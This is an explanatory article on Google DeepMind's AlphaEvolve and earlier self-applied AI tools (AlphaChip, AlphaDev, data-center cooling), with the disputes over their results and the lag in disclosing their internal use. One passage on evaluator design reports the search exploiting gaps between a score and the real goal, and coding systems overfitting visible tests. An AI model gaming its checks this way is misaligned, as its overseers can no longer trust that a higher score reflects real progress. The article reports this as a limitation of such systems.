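# Google's internal use of AlphaEvolve before its announcement in May 2025

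## How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It uses language models to rewrite a computer program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the post that announced the system on 14 May 2025, reported that one of the system's results, a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, had been in production in Google's data centers for over a year.

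A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Much of that text is computer code, so the model can also write code, but some of the code it writes looks right and is wrong. AlphaEvolve deals with this by running everything its models write and measuring the result. *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper behind the announcement (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes the method as an evolutionary algorithm in which the system keeps a pool of candidate programs, changes some of them, and uses their scores to choose which ones later rounds build on. The models come from Gemini, Google's family of language models.

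### One round of the loop

A person first supplies a complete program and puts a special comment before and after each part that AlphaEvolve may change. The marked code can be crude, such as a one-line function that always returns the same number, as long as the whole program runs.

The person also writes an evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drawing as many links as possible between 50 points without forming a triangle or a four-sided loop. The evaluator would run the candidate program to get a drawing, count the links, and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape.

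From here the software runs on its own. It selects one stored program to improve and a few others as inspiration, then builds a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt contains these programs with their scores, any background the user has supplied (equations, code, a research paper), and an instruction to improve the chosen program. In Novikov and colleagues' worked example, the program trains a small image classifier. The prompt includes an older version, whose classifier labels 79.6% of images correctly, and the current version, whose classifier labels 86.2% correctly.

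The model replies with an edit that gives the exact lines to remove, followed by their replacements. In the classifier example, the edit adds layers to the network and switches to a training method that keeps its parameters small. If a program is short, the model can rewrite all of it instead. Ordinary software then applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program, and saves the program and its scores in a database for later rounds to use. Progress accumulates in this database, while the language model stays the same throughout. A second, similar database holds the instructions in the prompt, which the model also rewrites.

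The user can arrange the tests in stages to avoid running the full set on broken or hopeless code. A new program first runs on a small case, which catches faulty code early, and it reaches each harder stage only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. Because AlphaEvolve needs comparatively few candidates, Novikov and colleagues could use about 100 hours of computing to test a single one, spread over many machines. They also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. They suspect that programs which excel in different ways have different structures, so including them in a prompt leads to more varied proposals.

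The version of AlphaEvolve described in the white paper used two models to generate proposals. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is faster, supplied many proposals, while Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower and stronger, supplied occasional better ones. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with an expensive one on a mathematical inequality. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but cost roughly a fifteenth as much per unit of text read and a thirtieth as much per unit written. It could therefore beat the published record for less money, at a total of a few dollars. On a harder problem, about geometric sets called Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only strong models did worse than runs that included the cheap one, perhaps because a weaker model's odder suggestions add variety.

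### How the store keeps variety

AlphaEvolve's program database draws on two older techniques, islands and MAP-Elites. Both help keep the system from refining only a single idea, as it soon would if it always built on its current best program.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, which Google DeepMind published on 14 December 2023, illustrates the island method. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch split its pool of programs into separate groups, or islands, which all started from the same program and evolved independently. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. This replaced lines of programs that had stopped improving with better ones, while keeping several lines going.

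Within an island, FunSearch grouped programs that had identical scores on every test input, and drew a group at random with a bias towards high scores. The chance of drawing group *i*, with overall score *s*ᵢ, was

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here *T*, the "temperature", sets the strength of the bias. At a high temperature, all groups have a similar chance of being chosen, and near zero, the top group is almost always chosen. FunSearch lowered *T* steadily as an island filled with programs and then reset it, so the search alternated between trying many ideas and concentrating on the best. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favored shorter programs.

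MAP-Elites maintains variety differently. The user picks some features of a solution, and the algorithm keeps the best solution it has found for each combination of those features (*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, 2015). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. The algorithm can then keep a short program with a middling score if no other short program scores higher, even when longer programs do.

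### FunSearch and bin packing

FunSearch already had the whole cycle of sampling, rewriting, scoring and storing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran it with Codey, a code-writing model from Google's earlier PaLM 2 family, and drew on the order of a million samples from the model to get their results. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems like this:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
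| Code under change | one Python function, 10 to 20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Testing one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Larger language models | no benefit | better results |
| Scores to improve | one | several at once |

One of FunSearch's published results concerned bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of fixed size as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one by one and each must go into a bin at once. People handle this with heuristics, short rules that give good decisions quickly without guaranteeing the best one. "First fit" puts an item into the first bin with room for it, and "best fit" puts it into the fullest bin that still has room. Assigning computing jobs to machines in a data center is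 a version of this problem, with the jobs as items and the machines as bins. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) listed this use of bin packing in the public announcement, *FunSearch*. They added that engineers could easily inspect the code FunSearch produced and might use it in industrial systems.

FunSearch evolved a function that takes the size of an item and the free space in each bin and returns a score for every bin. A fixed program then puts the item into the bin with the highest score. The scheduling rule that Google disclosed in 2025 has the same form, with processor capacity and memory in place of a single size. The search started from the best-fit heuristic. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins were used than a theoretical minimum, as a percentage of that minimum. The OR sets below are standard benchmarks. The Weibull sets draw item sizes from a bell-like distribution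 that resembles many real scheduling loads.

| | OR1 (120 items) | OR4 (1,000 items) | Weibull (5,000 items) | Weibull (100,000 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The evolved rules put an item in a bin if it leaves almost no gap, and otherwise choose a bin that will still have plenty of room. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains that this avoids wasting space. In the OR sets, each bin holds 150 units and no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of less than 20 units can't be filled. FunSearch's rule accepts gaps of up to 7 units and avoids those between 7 and 21.

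Outside researchers could reproduce the gain, and soon with much less computing. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reports an independent version of the search that also beat best fit on the OR benchmarks. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024), which appeared a month after FunSearch, describes a system that evolved competitive bin-packing rules with a few thousand model queries. By early 2024, anyone who followed the field could see that language models could write useful packing rules and that Google was considering their use in data centers, but there was no public sign that such a rule was running.

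Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five evolved rules, three of them from FunSearch, on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Plain best fit came first overall. One FunSearch rule for the OR sets came second, and the rule for the Weibull sets came last on every collection. Herrmann and Pallez wrote a rule with two adjustable thresholds and tuned it within minutes on a laptop. It used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the distribution for which FunSearch had evolved that rule. They concede that it may have helped to know in advance that something better than best fit existed. They also dispute the claim that the evolved code is easy to understand, because they had to run experiments on the Weibull rule to explain it, as they would with a black box.

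These are good objections to calling the bin-packing rules a scientific discovery, but they matter less to a company that wants to pack jobs onto its own machines. A rule that works on only one kind of load is fine if the company has that kind of load, as long as someone checks the rule on recent data and replaces it when the load changes. However, the laptop result suggests that a skilled engineer might have found comparable savings by hand, once someone thought to look.

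### The ablations, and how much the base model matters

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two mathematical tasks, removing one part of AlphaEvolve at a time to see how much worse the rest performed. The first was finding ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications of single numbers. For two 4×4 grids, the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, a method from 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's best program found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The second concerned kissing numbers, which count how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known count from 592 to 593.

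On both tasks, the researchers tested one version of AlphaEvolve without evolution, so the model received the same starting program every time, and another without background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication alone, they tested three more versions: one that did not evolve the instructions, one that changed a single function instead of the whole file, and one that used a single small language model instead of the mixture. They averaged three runs of each version. Every change made the results worse, by a margin the researchers considered significant.

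The small-model result is the one that bears on AlphaEvolve's future. If a better language model makes the same loop produce better programs, then AlphaEvolve improves whenever Gemini does, with no new work on the loop. Google DeepMind said in the announcement that it expected this. But the only direct evidence is one comparison on one task. The cheap model's failure on Nikodym sets also supports it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues, however, had found FunSearch's results, including those on bin packing, "not too sensitive" to the choice of model. A strong model seems to matter more when the code is longer and harder to write. The scoring rule in Google's data centers is short and relatively easy to write, so it is weak evidence of what a stronger model would add.

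Later work casts doubt on how much the evolutionary search contributes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested each method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with $20 of model use per problem. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they compared against ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. One simple method, which asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for many independent programs and keeps the best, equaled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A variant that shows the model a random selection of earlier working programs equaled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four.

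The kissing number was a clear exception. Both simple methods stopped at 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve at 402, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so evolution may not explain the whole gap. The kissing number, where the simple methods failed most clearly, is also one of the two tasks in Google's ablations, so evolution may matter less on other tasks than those ablations suggest.

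Gideoni and colleagues argue that how a person sets up the problem matters more than the search method. On one of the nine problems, a bound called the uncertainty inequality, every method they tried improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better), as AlphaEvolve had. When they rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a paper on another open system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also reports good results for the money from models that anyone can download.

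Some of the improvement in such systems also comes from less inventive changes than the word "evolution" suggests. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems. The most common kind of edit adjusted numbers in the code. About 30% of the lines that models added were exact copies of lines that earlier edits had deleted. The best program was typically four to six edits from the starting one, and most of the other edits did not lead to it. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, whose matrix-multiplication program took 15 successive edits, some of which changed the structure of the method. Still, the findings are a reason not to treat a higher score as proof of a new idea.

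### The need for an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions a machine can score. Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation, and it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had set a stricter condition for FunSearch. They said the score should show degrees of improvement, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to a solution. The commercial version of AlphaEvolve also requires automatic scoring. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the program store and the prompt sampler as parts of the service, and treats the design of the evaluator separately.

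Writing an evaluator is hard because the search will exploit any gap between the score and the real goal. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in problems where a quantity had to stay positive everywhere. The evaluator checked it only at separate points, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that took advantage of the spaces between them. Pelleriti and colleagues found a related failure when they rescored programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked, tuning programs to the visible tests at the expense of the hidden ones.

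AlphaEvolve therefore requires considerable human work, although accounts differ on how much. Georgiev and colleagues usually prepared a problem within a few hours, and found that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead to valid solutions. Both accounts could be accurate if correcting a setup takes much longer than making the first attempt.

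A large technology company's own computing systems suit these conditions unusually well. The company already has the records and test equipment to measure running time, chip area and idle capacity, and a small saving repeats for as long as the system runs. Google applied AlphaEvolve to data-center scheduling, to a kernel (a small, heavily used program that performs one operation on an AI chip) used in training Gemini, and to a circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the AI chip Google designs for itself.

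### Internal deployment, self-applied gains and disclosure lag

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines it similarly, as a provider making its own model or system available within the provider itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), published a month before the AlphaEvolve announcement, acknowledged a "significant information gap" about how developers do this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the gap to the lack of any outward signal, such as a product release, that would tell governments and the public that a system exists.

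A self-applied gain is an improvement that a developer's AI makes to the developer's own computing, chips, software or models. It can outlast the internal deployment that produced it. For example, the scheduling rule is a few lines of ordinary code, and it would have kept saving capacity even if Google had switched AlphaEvolve off once the rule was installed. An inspector who looked only for AI systems running in the data centers would have missed the rule.

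When such gains help build a better AI, which then finds more of them, the process becomes recursive self-improvement. Novikov and colleagues saw a modest version of this in their own results, but called the gains "moderate" and said each loop, from an improvement to a better AlphaEvolve, took "on the order of months".

Google used the scheduling rule in production for more than a year before publicly disclosing that use. That was long enough for at least one such turn to finish before anyone outside Google knew that the first had begun. The announcement gives no comparable figure for the kernel or the chip circuit.

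## 2016 to 2024: AlphaChip and earlier AI tools that Google used on itself

Before AlphaEvolve, Google had announced at least three AI systems that improved its own computing. One adjusted the cooling in its data centers, one arranged the parts of its TPU chips, and one found faster versions of small routines that many programs share. The chip system, AlphaChip, has the longest public record. Google described the method in April 2020, and the first chip known to use it went to the factory that August. Google announced its use in production in June 2021, and figures for each chip generation followed in 2024. Outside researchers still dispute whether the method beats the alternatives.

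### How AlphaChip lays out part of a chip

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks, such as a memory controller, and lay out each block separately. A block contains macros, which are large parts such as memory arrays, and far more standard cells, which are small pieces of logic. A file called the netlist records which parts must be wired together. AlphaChip decides where the macros go, a job that can take people weeks or months. It does not change the logic, whereas AlphaEvolve later changed a TPU circuit itself.

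AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Placement Optimization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) describes placement as a reinforcement learning problem in which the program assigns the nodes of a graph to limited resources under constraints. Google DeepMind's September 2024 post, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, compares the task to a board game in which the board is an empty chip and each move places one part.

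*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in the public version of the code. Software first divides the block's area into a grid and groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters, because placing each cell separately would take far too many moves. A neural network then places the macros one at a time, each at the center of a grid square. After the last macro, an older method positions the clusters by treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. The program computes a score only after this step, so on Ariane, an open-source processor that both sides of the later dispute used as a test, the network makes 133 moves before it gets any reward.

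To choose good moves, the network uses information about how the parts connect, which comes from a graph neural network that treats each part as a node and each connection as an edge. For each connection, the graph network combines the numbers that describe the two connected parts. It then updates each part's description by averaging the results over that part's connections. After several rounds, the description of a macro reflects the parts around it as well as its own size and shape. The same calculation works on any netlist, so the network can apply what it learned on one block to another.

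Google therefore pre-trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs before running it on new ones. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that on Ariane, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained one reached in six.

The reward is the negative of a cost with three terms:

cost = W + 0.5 D + 0.5 C

*W* measures wire length, *D* density (how tightly the parts crowd together) and *C* congestion (how many wires compete for the same space). The weights are adjustable, and these are the ones that Cheng and colleagues used on the advice of Google engineers. To estimate the length of one net, a group of pins that need connecting, the program draws the smallest box around the pins and adds its width to its height:

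length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

It then sums these lengths over all nets and rescales the total. In a reference run that Google published for Ariane, *W* was 0.098, *D* was 0.511 and *C* was 0.868, which gave a cost of about 0.787.

The cost omits power use and timing (whether signals arrive soon enough), because engineers can measure these properly only after the wires are routed, which is a much slower stage. Cheng and colleagues checked how well the cost predicts the final result on 30 layouts of Ariane. On a scale from −1 to 1, its rank correlation was 0.40 with the final wire length, 0.32 with power, and below 0.1 with both measures of timing. They conclude that the cost is a poor target for optimization. When an earlier version of the study reported a similar finding, Goldie and colleagues pointed out that machine learning often works with weakly correlated targets, such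 as next-word prediction in language models. That makes a weak correlation tolerable, but a reduction in wire length still doesn't show that a chip is faster.

### What Google disclosed, and when

Google published the method before its first known use in production. The preprint *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (April 2020) reported layouts "superior or comparable to human experts on modern accelerators", meaning AI chips. It described the work as a collaboration between Google's researchers and the company's chip implementation group, which suggested that Google might use the method on its own chips. The two lead researchers also explained the method on Google's research blog on 23 April.

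In August 2020, Google taped out TPU v5e (sent its finished design for manufacture) with ten AlphaChip layouts. On 9 June 2021, the day *Nature* published an improved version of the method, Google announced in a note added to Goldie and Mirhoseini's 2020 blog post, *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that it had used the improved methods in production to design its next generation of TPUs. The announcement came about ten months after the tape-out, and the general method was already public during that time.

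The 2021 announcement did not show how much the method had improved production chips. Google first published results by generation in September 2024, in an addendum to the *Nature* paper and an accompanying post that introduced the name AlphaChip. Bar graphs in the post compare AlphaChip's average wire length with that of layouts by Google's own TPU designers. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported the numbers for the first and last of the three generations. Goldie and colleagues supplied the dates and the block count for the middle generation in November.

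| TPU generation | Taped out | Blocks placed by AlphaChip | Average reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| v5p | September 2021 | 15 | between 3.2% and 6.2% |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

The range for v5p follows from Goldie and colleagues' statement that the margin over human experts widened with each generation. They also said that AlphaChip handled a larger share of the blocks each time, but readers can't calculate that share from the table because it omits the total number of blocks in each chip. The table also has no figures for power, speed or cost. If engineers kept AlphaChip's layout only where it beat their own, the averages would leave out the blocks on which it did worse.

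Google's statement of use came within a year of the first chip, but the first measurements came four years after it. Even then, Goldie and colleagues listed seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, Google's data-center processor, but added that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had used AlphaChip in other hardware "that we cannot yet disclose". This is direct evidence that a developer can publish a method and release code for it while keeping some of its own uses secret.

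### The re-evaluation by Cheng and colleagues

The dispute began inside Google. In 2022 a group of Google engineers and outside co-authors wrote a paper arguing that a well-built version of simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, produced better layouts than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps most of the improvements, but it sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the paper after an internal committee judged that the experiments did not support the paper's claims.

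Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, posted the first outside re-evaluation in February 2023. They rebuilt the parts that Google had not released and found that annealing, a commercial tool and human experts generally did better than Google's code. Goldie and colleagues replied that the study had not run AlphaChip as the *Nature* paper described. The San Diego group then enlarged the study to meet their objections:

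| Objection by Goldie and colleagues | Answer in the enlarged study | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Starts from Google's own model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and separately pre-trains new ones | Google recommends practice on blocks like the target, and the study could do this for only a few designs |
| Too little computing: 26 processes gathering experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | 256 processes and 8 graphics processors, a setup that a 2022 Google paper recommends | The hardware is still half of the original |
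| Training stopped too early | Twice as many rounds, and repeats of failed runs | Some runs still failed to settle |
| Manufacturing processes too old (45 and 12 nanometers) | Adds 7-nanometer designs, including the only one that Google has released | Nothing newer than 7 nanometers |
| Rewritten code may contain errors | Scores every layout with Google's own program | Rewritten code still guides the annealing search |
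| The commercial tool was newer than AlphaChip | Compares three versions of the tool, two of them older than the *Nature* paper, with similar results | The comparison covers one design |
| Test files not available to others | Publishes designs, scripts and data | One commercial process remains confidential |
| No peer review | An engineering journal accepted the study in December 2025 | None |

The main comparison covers three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had a lower cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip's three wins were all on MemPoolGroup, the largest design. Annealing also had shorter final wires in seven cases, but AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six. The commercial tool, from the software company Cadence, had the shortest wires in eight cases. On the two larger designs, human experts beat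 AlphaChip in five of six cases.

The methods differed even more in how much computing they needed. For one version of a processor called BlackParrot, AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 hours on a single processor, compared with about 900 for annealing and less than 3 for the Cadence tool. The difference matters because Google presented AlphaChip as fast, although the computing costs little compared with designing a new chip.

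Google's own 7-nanometer version of Ariane is the closest thing to a shared test. Cheng and colleagues got a cost of 0.761 on it with AlphaChip, where lower is better. Google's reference run got 0.787, so they had probably set AlphaChip up correctly. Annealing did better than both, at 0.750. Estimated wire length was 14% shorter with annealing than with AlphaChip, and 21% shorter with the Cadence tool.

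Pre-training helped, but less than Goldie and colleagues had argued. On three versions of Ariane, a network trained from scratch took about as long to reach a good layout as a pre-trained one. But on a design made of four copies of Ariane, with 532 macros, AlphaChip succeeded only with pre-training. Annealing still found a better layout for that design in about a twentieth of the time.

### Markov's critique and the replies

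Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design software and a co-author of the paper that Google had declined to publish, collected the criticisms in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). He compares the San Diego results with those of the unpublished Google paper and argues that two separate teams reached the same conclusions. The article reports no new experiments.

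Markov's charge about starting positions is the easiest to resolve. Before AlphaChip ran, Google's software used positions from a commercial tool to help group the standard cells, which the *Nature* paper did not disclose. In the first San Diego study, those positions improved important measures by 7 to 10%. Goldie and colleagues answered that the positions are never given to the network. When they removed the step on one TPU block, wire length improved slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133. The enlarged San Diego study also found no clear benefit from the positions on a 7-nanometer Ariane. The omission made the paper harder to reproduce, but the starting positions probably don't explain AlphaChip's results.

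Markov also argues that the *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. He says the paper's version of annealing lacked useful moves, and that the paper ran RePlAce, a free placement program from San Diego, on clustered circuits, which its developers had not designed it to handle. Goldie and colleagues reply that they corresponded at length about the right settings with Kahng, who helped write RePlAce. They also say that Google's committee received scripts with which AlphaChip beat the stronger annealing program. Outsiders can't rerun that internal comparison, but the San Diego results on public designs support Markov.

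AlphaChip may also have been trained on blocks very similar to those in its test. Markov calls such leakage likely, because a later Google paper found that training on earlier versions of the same design helped more than training on varied blocks. Goldie and colleagues deny any leakage and say that Markov has no evidence for it. Outsiders can't check either claim, because Google hasn't released the TPU blocks used for training or those used for testing. For routine use inside Google, though, training on an earlier version of a chip would be a sensible shortcut.

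The two sides also disagree about how much of the method is public. Goldie and colleagues say that every line of the learning code is available and that another Google team reproduced the results before the release. Markov notes that the annealing code from the original comparison is missing. Cheng and colleagues note that two important components are available only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. As of November 2025, they knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by others.

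Google also used AlphaChip in three generations of TPU, which it would seem to have had little reason to do if AlphaChip were worse than existing tools. Markov suggests that the company may have been "dogfooding", using its own product for the sake of using it, on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars. They add that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip had outperformed human experts on the measurements. This is a good reason to think the layouts were at least adequate, but it doesn't show that they were better than what a commercial tool would have produced.

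In May 2020, Google privately compared AlphaChip with human designers and two leading commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing their source, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Goldie and colleagues say that the vendors' licenses forbid a public comparison.

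This result and the San Diego findings can both be right. AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks after pre-training on earlier ones and do badly on unfamiliar processors, much as FunSearch's packing rules worked on one kind of load and failed on others. But the paper that Google declined to publish had also used 20 TPU blocks, and its authors found little benefit from pre-training. So people with access to Google's private designs disagreed too, which is a reason for caution about any summary the company chose to release.

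### How *Nature* handled the complaints

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims, and began a second round of peer review. A commentary that had introduced the paper in the same journal was retracted by its author. In April 2024, an editor told Goldie and colleagues that there was "little that actually needs correcting", according to a letter they quote. The journal published their addendum that September and removed the note.

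Markov replied that the addendum resolved none of the major concerns. His article also repeats allegations of fraud from a lawsuit against Google by an engineer the company had fired in 2022. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the engineer had admitted to having no evidence of fraud. *Nature*'s decision supports the paper's integrity, but a comparison with commercial tools on publicly available designs is still missing.

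Communications of the ACM requested benchmark results from Google and DeepMind for *Updates Spark Uproar*, its news report on the 2024 release, but received none. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told the magazine that layouts from Google's public code needed about 35% more wiring than RePlAce's, averaged over 18 chips. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said that outsiders could neither verify Google's claims nor say they were wrong.

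Several of the people involved had something at stake. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped create AlphaChip, Kahng helped create RePlAce, and Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. These interests would matter less if the relevant data were public, but most are private. Google has not published the number and size of macros in its TPU blocks, how full the blocks are, how much effort its human designers put in, or how AlphaChip changed the speed and power of a finished chip. The public can be fairly confident that Google used AlphaChip's layouts. Public tests mostly suggest that the layouts did not make TPUs better than the best other tools would have, but only Google has run tests on TPUs themselves.

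### Data-center cooling and AlphaDev

The cooling work is an older and simpler case. In July 2016, DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centers by up to 40%. The system learned from past sensor readings to predict how changing settings such as pump speeds would affect energy use, and it recommended better settings. The announcement gave no date for the first use, but the delay between use and announcement was probably short, because DeepMind's researchers had joined the project only months earlier. Outsiders received percentages and a graph from a day of testing, but no operating data to check them against.

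AlphaDev, which DeepMind announced on 7 June 2023, also treats its task as a game. Each move adds one low-level instruction to a program, and the reward depends on whether the program is correct and how fast it runs. AlphaDev found faster ways to sort very short lists, a step that larger sorting programs repeat many times. The new routines were up to 70% faster on short sequences, but only about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000 items.

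DeepMind had submitted the sorting routines to a standard library for the C++ programming language in January 2022, about 17 months before the announcement. The library's maintainers reviewed the code before accepting it. In January 2023, DeepMind added a routine for hashing, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup, to one of Google's open-source libraries. The public note on that change credited "AlphaZero findings", after the game-playing system on which AlphaDev builds. Programmers who followed these libraries could see the new routines, and some sign of their origin, before the announcement. Anyone could measure the routines' speed without DeepMind's help, which was never possible with a TPU layout.

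In the table, "first public statement" means the first announcement that Google was using the system's results, and "unknown" means that no public source gives the date.

| System | First known use | First public statement | Lag | Published for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center cooling | Unknown | July 2016 | Unknown, probably months | Percentage savings and a graph from testing |
| AlphaChip | August 2020, in TPU v5e | 9 June 2021 | About 10 months | *Nature* paper; most of the code from January 2022; one Google test design; a pre-trained model in 2024; no TPU blocks |
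| AlphaDev | Unknown inside Google; sorting code submitted to a public library in January 2022 | 7 June 2023 for the system; a code note in January 2023 for hashing | Unknown; about 17 months from the sorting submission to the announcement | *Nature* paper and the finished sorting and hashing code |

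## 2024 to May 2025: a scheduling rule in use before it was announced

Unlike AlphaDev's routines, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule went into private software called Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centers. People outside Google can't see changes to Borg, so they had no way to notice that a language model had written part of it.

### Borg and stranded resources

*Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that manages machines in large groups called cells. The median cell had about 10,000 machines. For each job, users can request any amount of processor capacity, memory, disk space and other resources, and their requests vary widely. They requested less than a tenth of a processor for a fifth of low-priority tasks, while some large tasks needed most of a machine.

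Stranding happens when a machine runs out of one resource but still has plenty of another. Suppose a machine has 8 free processors and 128 gigabytes (GB) of free memory, and two jobs each need 4 processors and 16 GB. If Borg puts both jobs there, they take all the processors and leave 96 GB of memory. No other job can use that memory until one of them finishes, because every job also needs some processor capacity.

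This is bin packing with two quantities, processor capacity and memory. A machine can be nearly out of one and still have plenty of the other, so a good packing rule has to consider the balance of the remaining space as well as its amount. Demand for the two is also uneven. In a representative cell, Verma and colleagues found that high-priority jobs held about 70% of the processor capacity but only about 55% of the memory.

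Borg chooses a machine for a job in two steps. First it finds the machines that meet the job's requirements and have enough capacity, including capacity it could free by stopping less important work. Then it scores those machines and picks the best. The score covers several goals besides tight packing, such as stopping as little other work as possible and spreading the parts of a job across different power supplies so that one failure does not stop them all.

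Google's engineers had already reworked the packing part of the score more than once. The original method spread work across all the machines, so each had room for a surge in demand but few had enough space for a large job. Best fit instead keeps some machines empty for large jobs, but it hurts jobs that have sudden bursts of activity or whose owners underestimated what they would need. By 2015, Borg used a mixture of the two that aimed to reduce stranding and packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one real machine. The method tries to leave free space in shapes that suit the jobs Google expects next.

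### The rule and a worked example

Novikov and colleagues published AlphaEvolve's rule as a seven-line function. For each feasible machine, it calculates two fractions:

c = processors required / processors free

m = memory required / memory free

It then combines them into a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg assigns the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. Every score is negative, so the highest is the one closest to zero. The table shows the scores of three machines for a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory.

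| Free on the machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 8 processors, 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 |
| 16 processors, 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |

The last two terms of the formula penalize imbalance. The ratio m/c compares the job's memory per processor with the machine's free memory per processor. When these amounts match, m/c and c/m are both 1 and add up to 2, their lowest possible total. The job in the example needs 4 GB per processor. The first and third machines also have 4 GB free per processor, but the second has 16, so its ratios add up to 4.25. Placing the job there would leave 4 processors and 112 GB, or 28 GB per processor, making it more likely that some of the machine's memory would be stranded.

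The same lopsided machine suits a job that needs 4 processors and 64 GB. For that job, the second machine scores −3 and the third scores −5.5, while the first doesn't have enough memory. The rule keeps ordinary jobs off the machine with spare memory so that it is available for a job that can use that memory.

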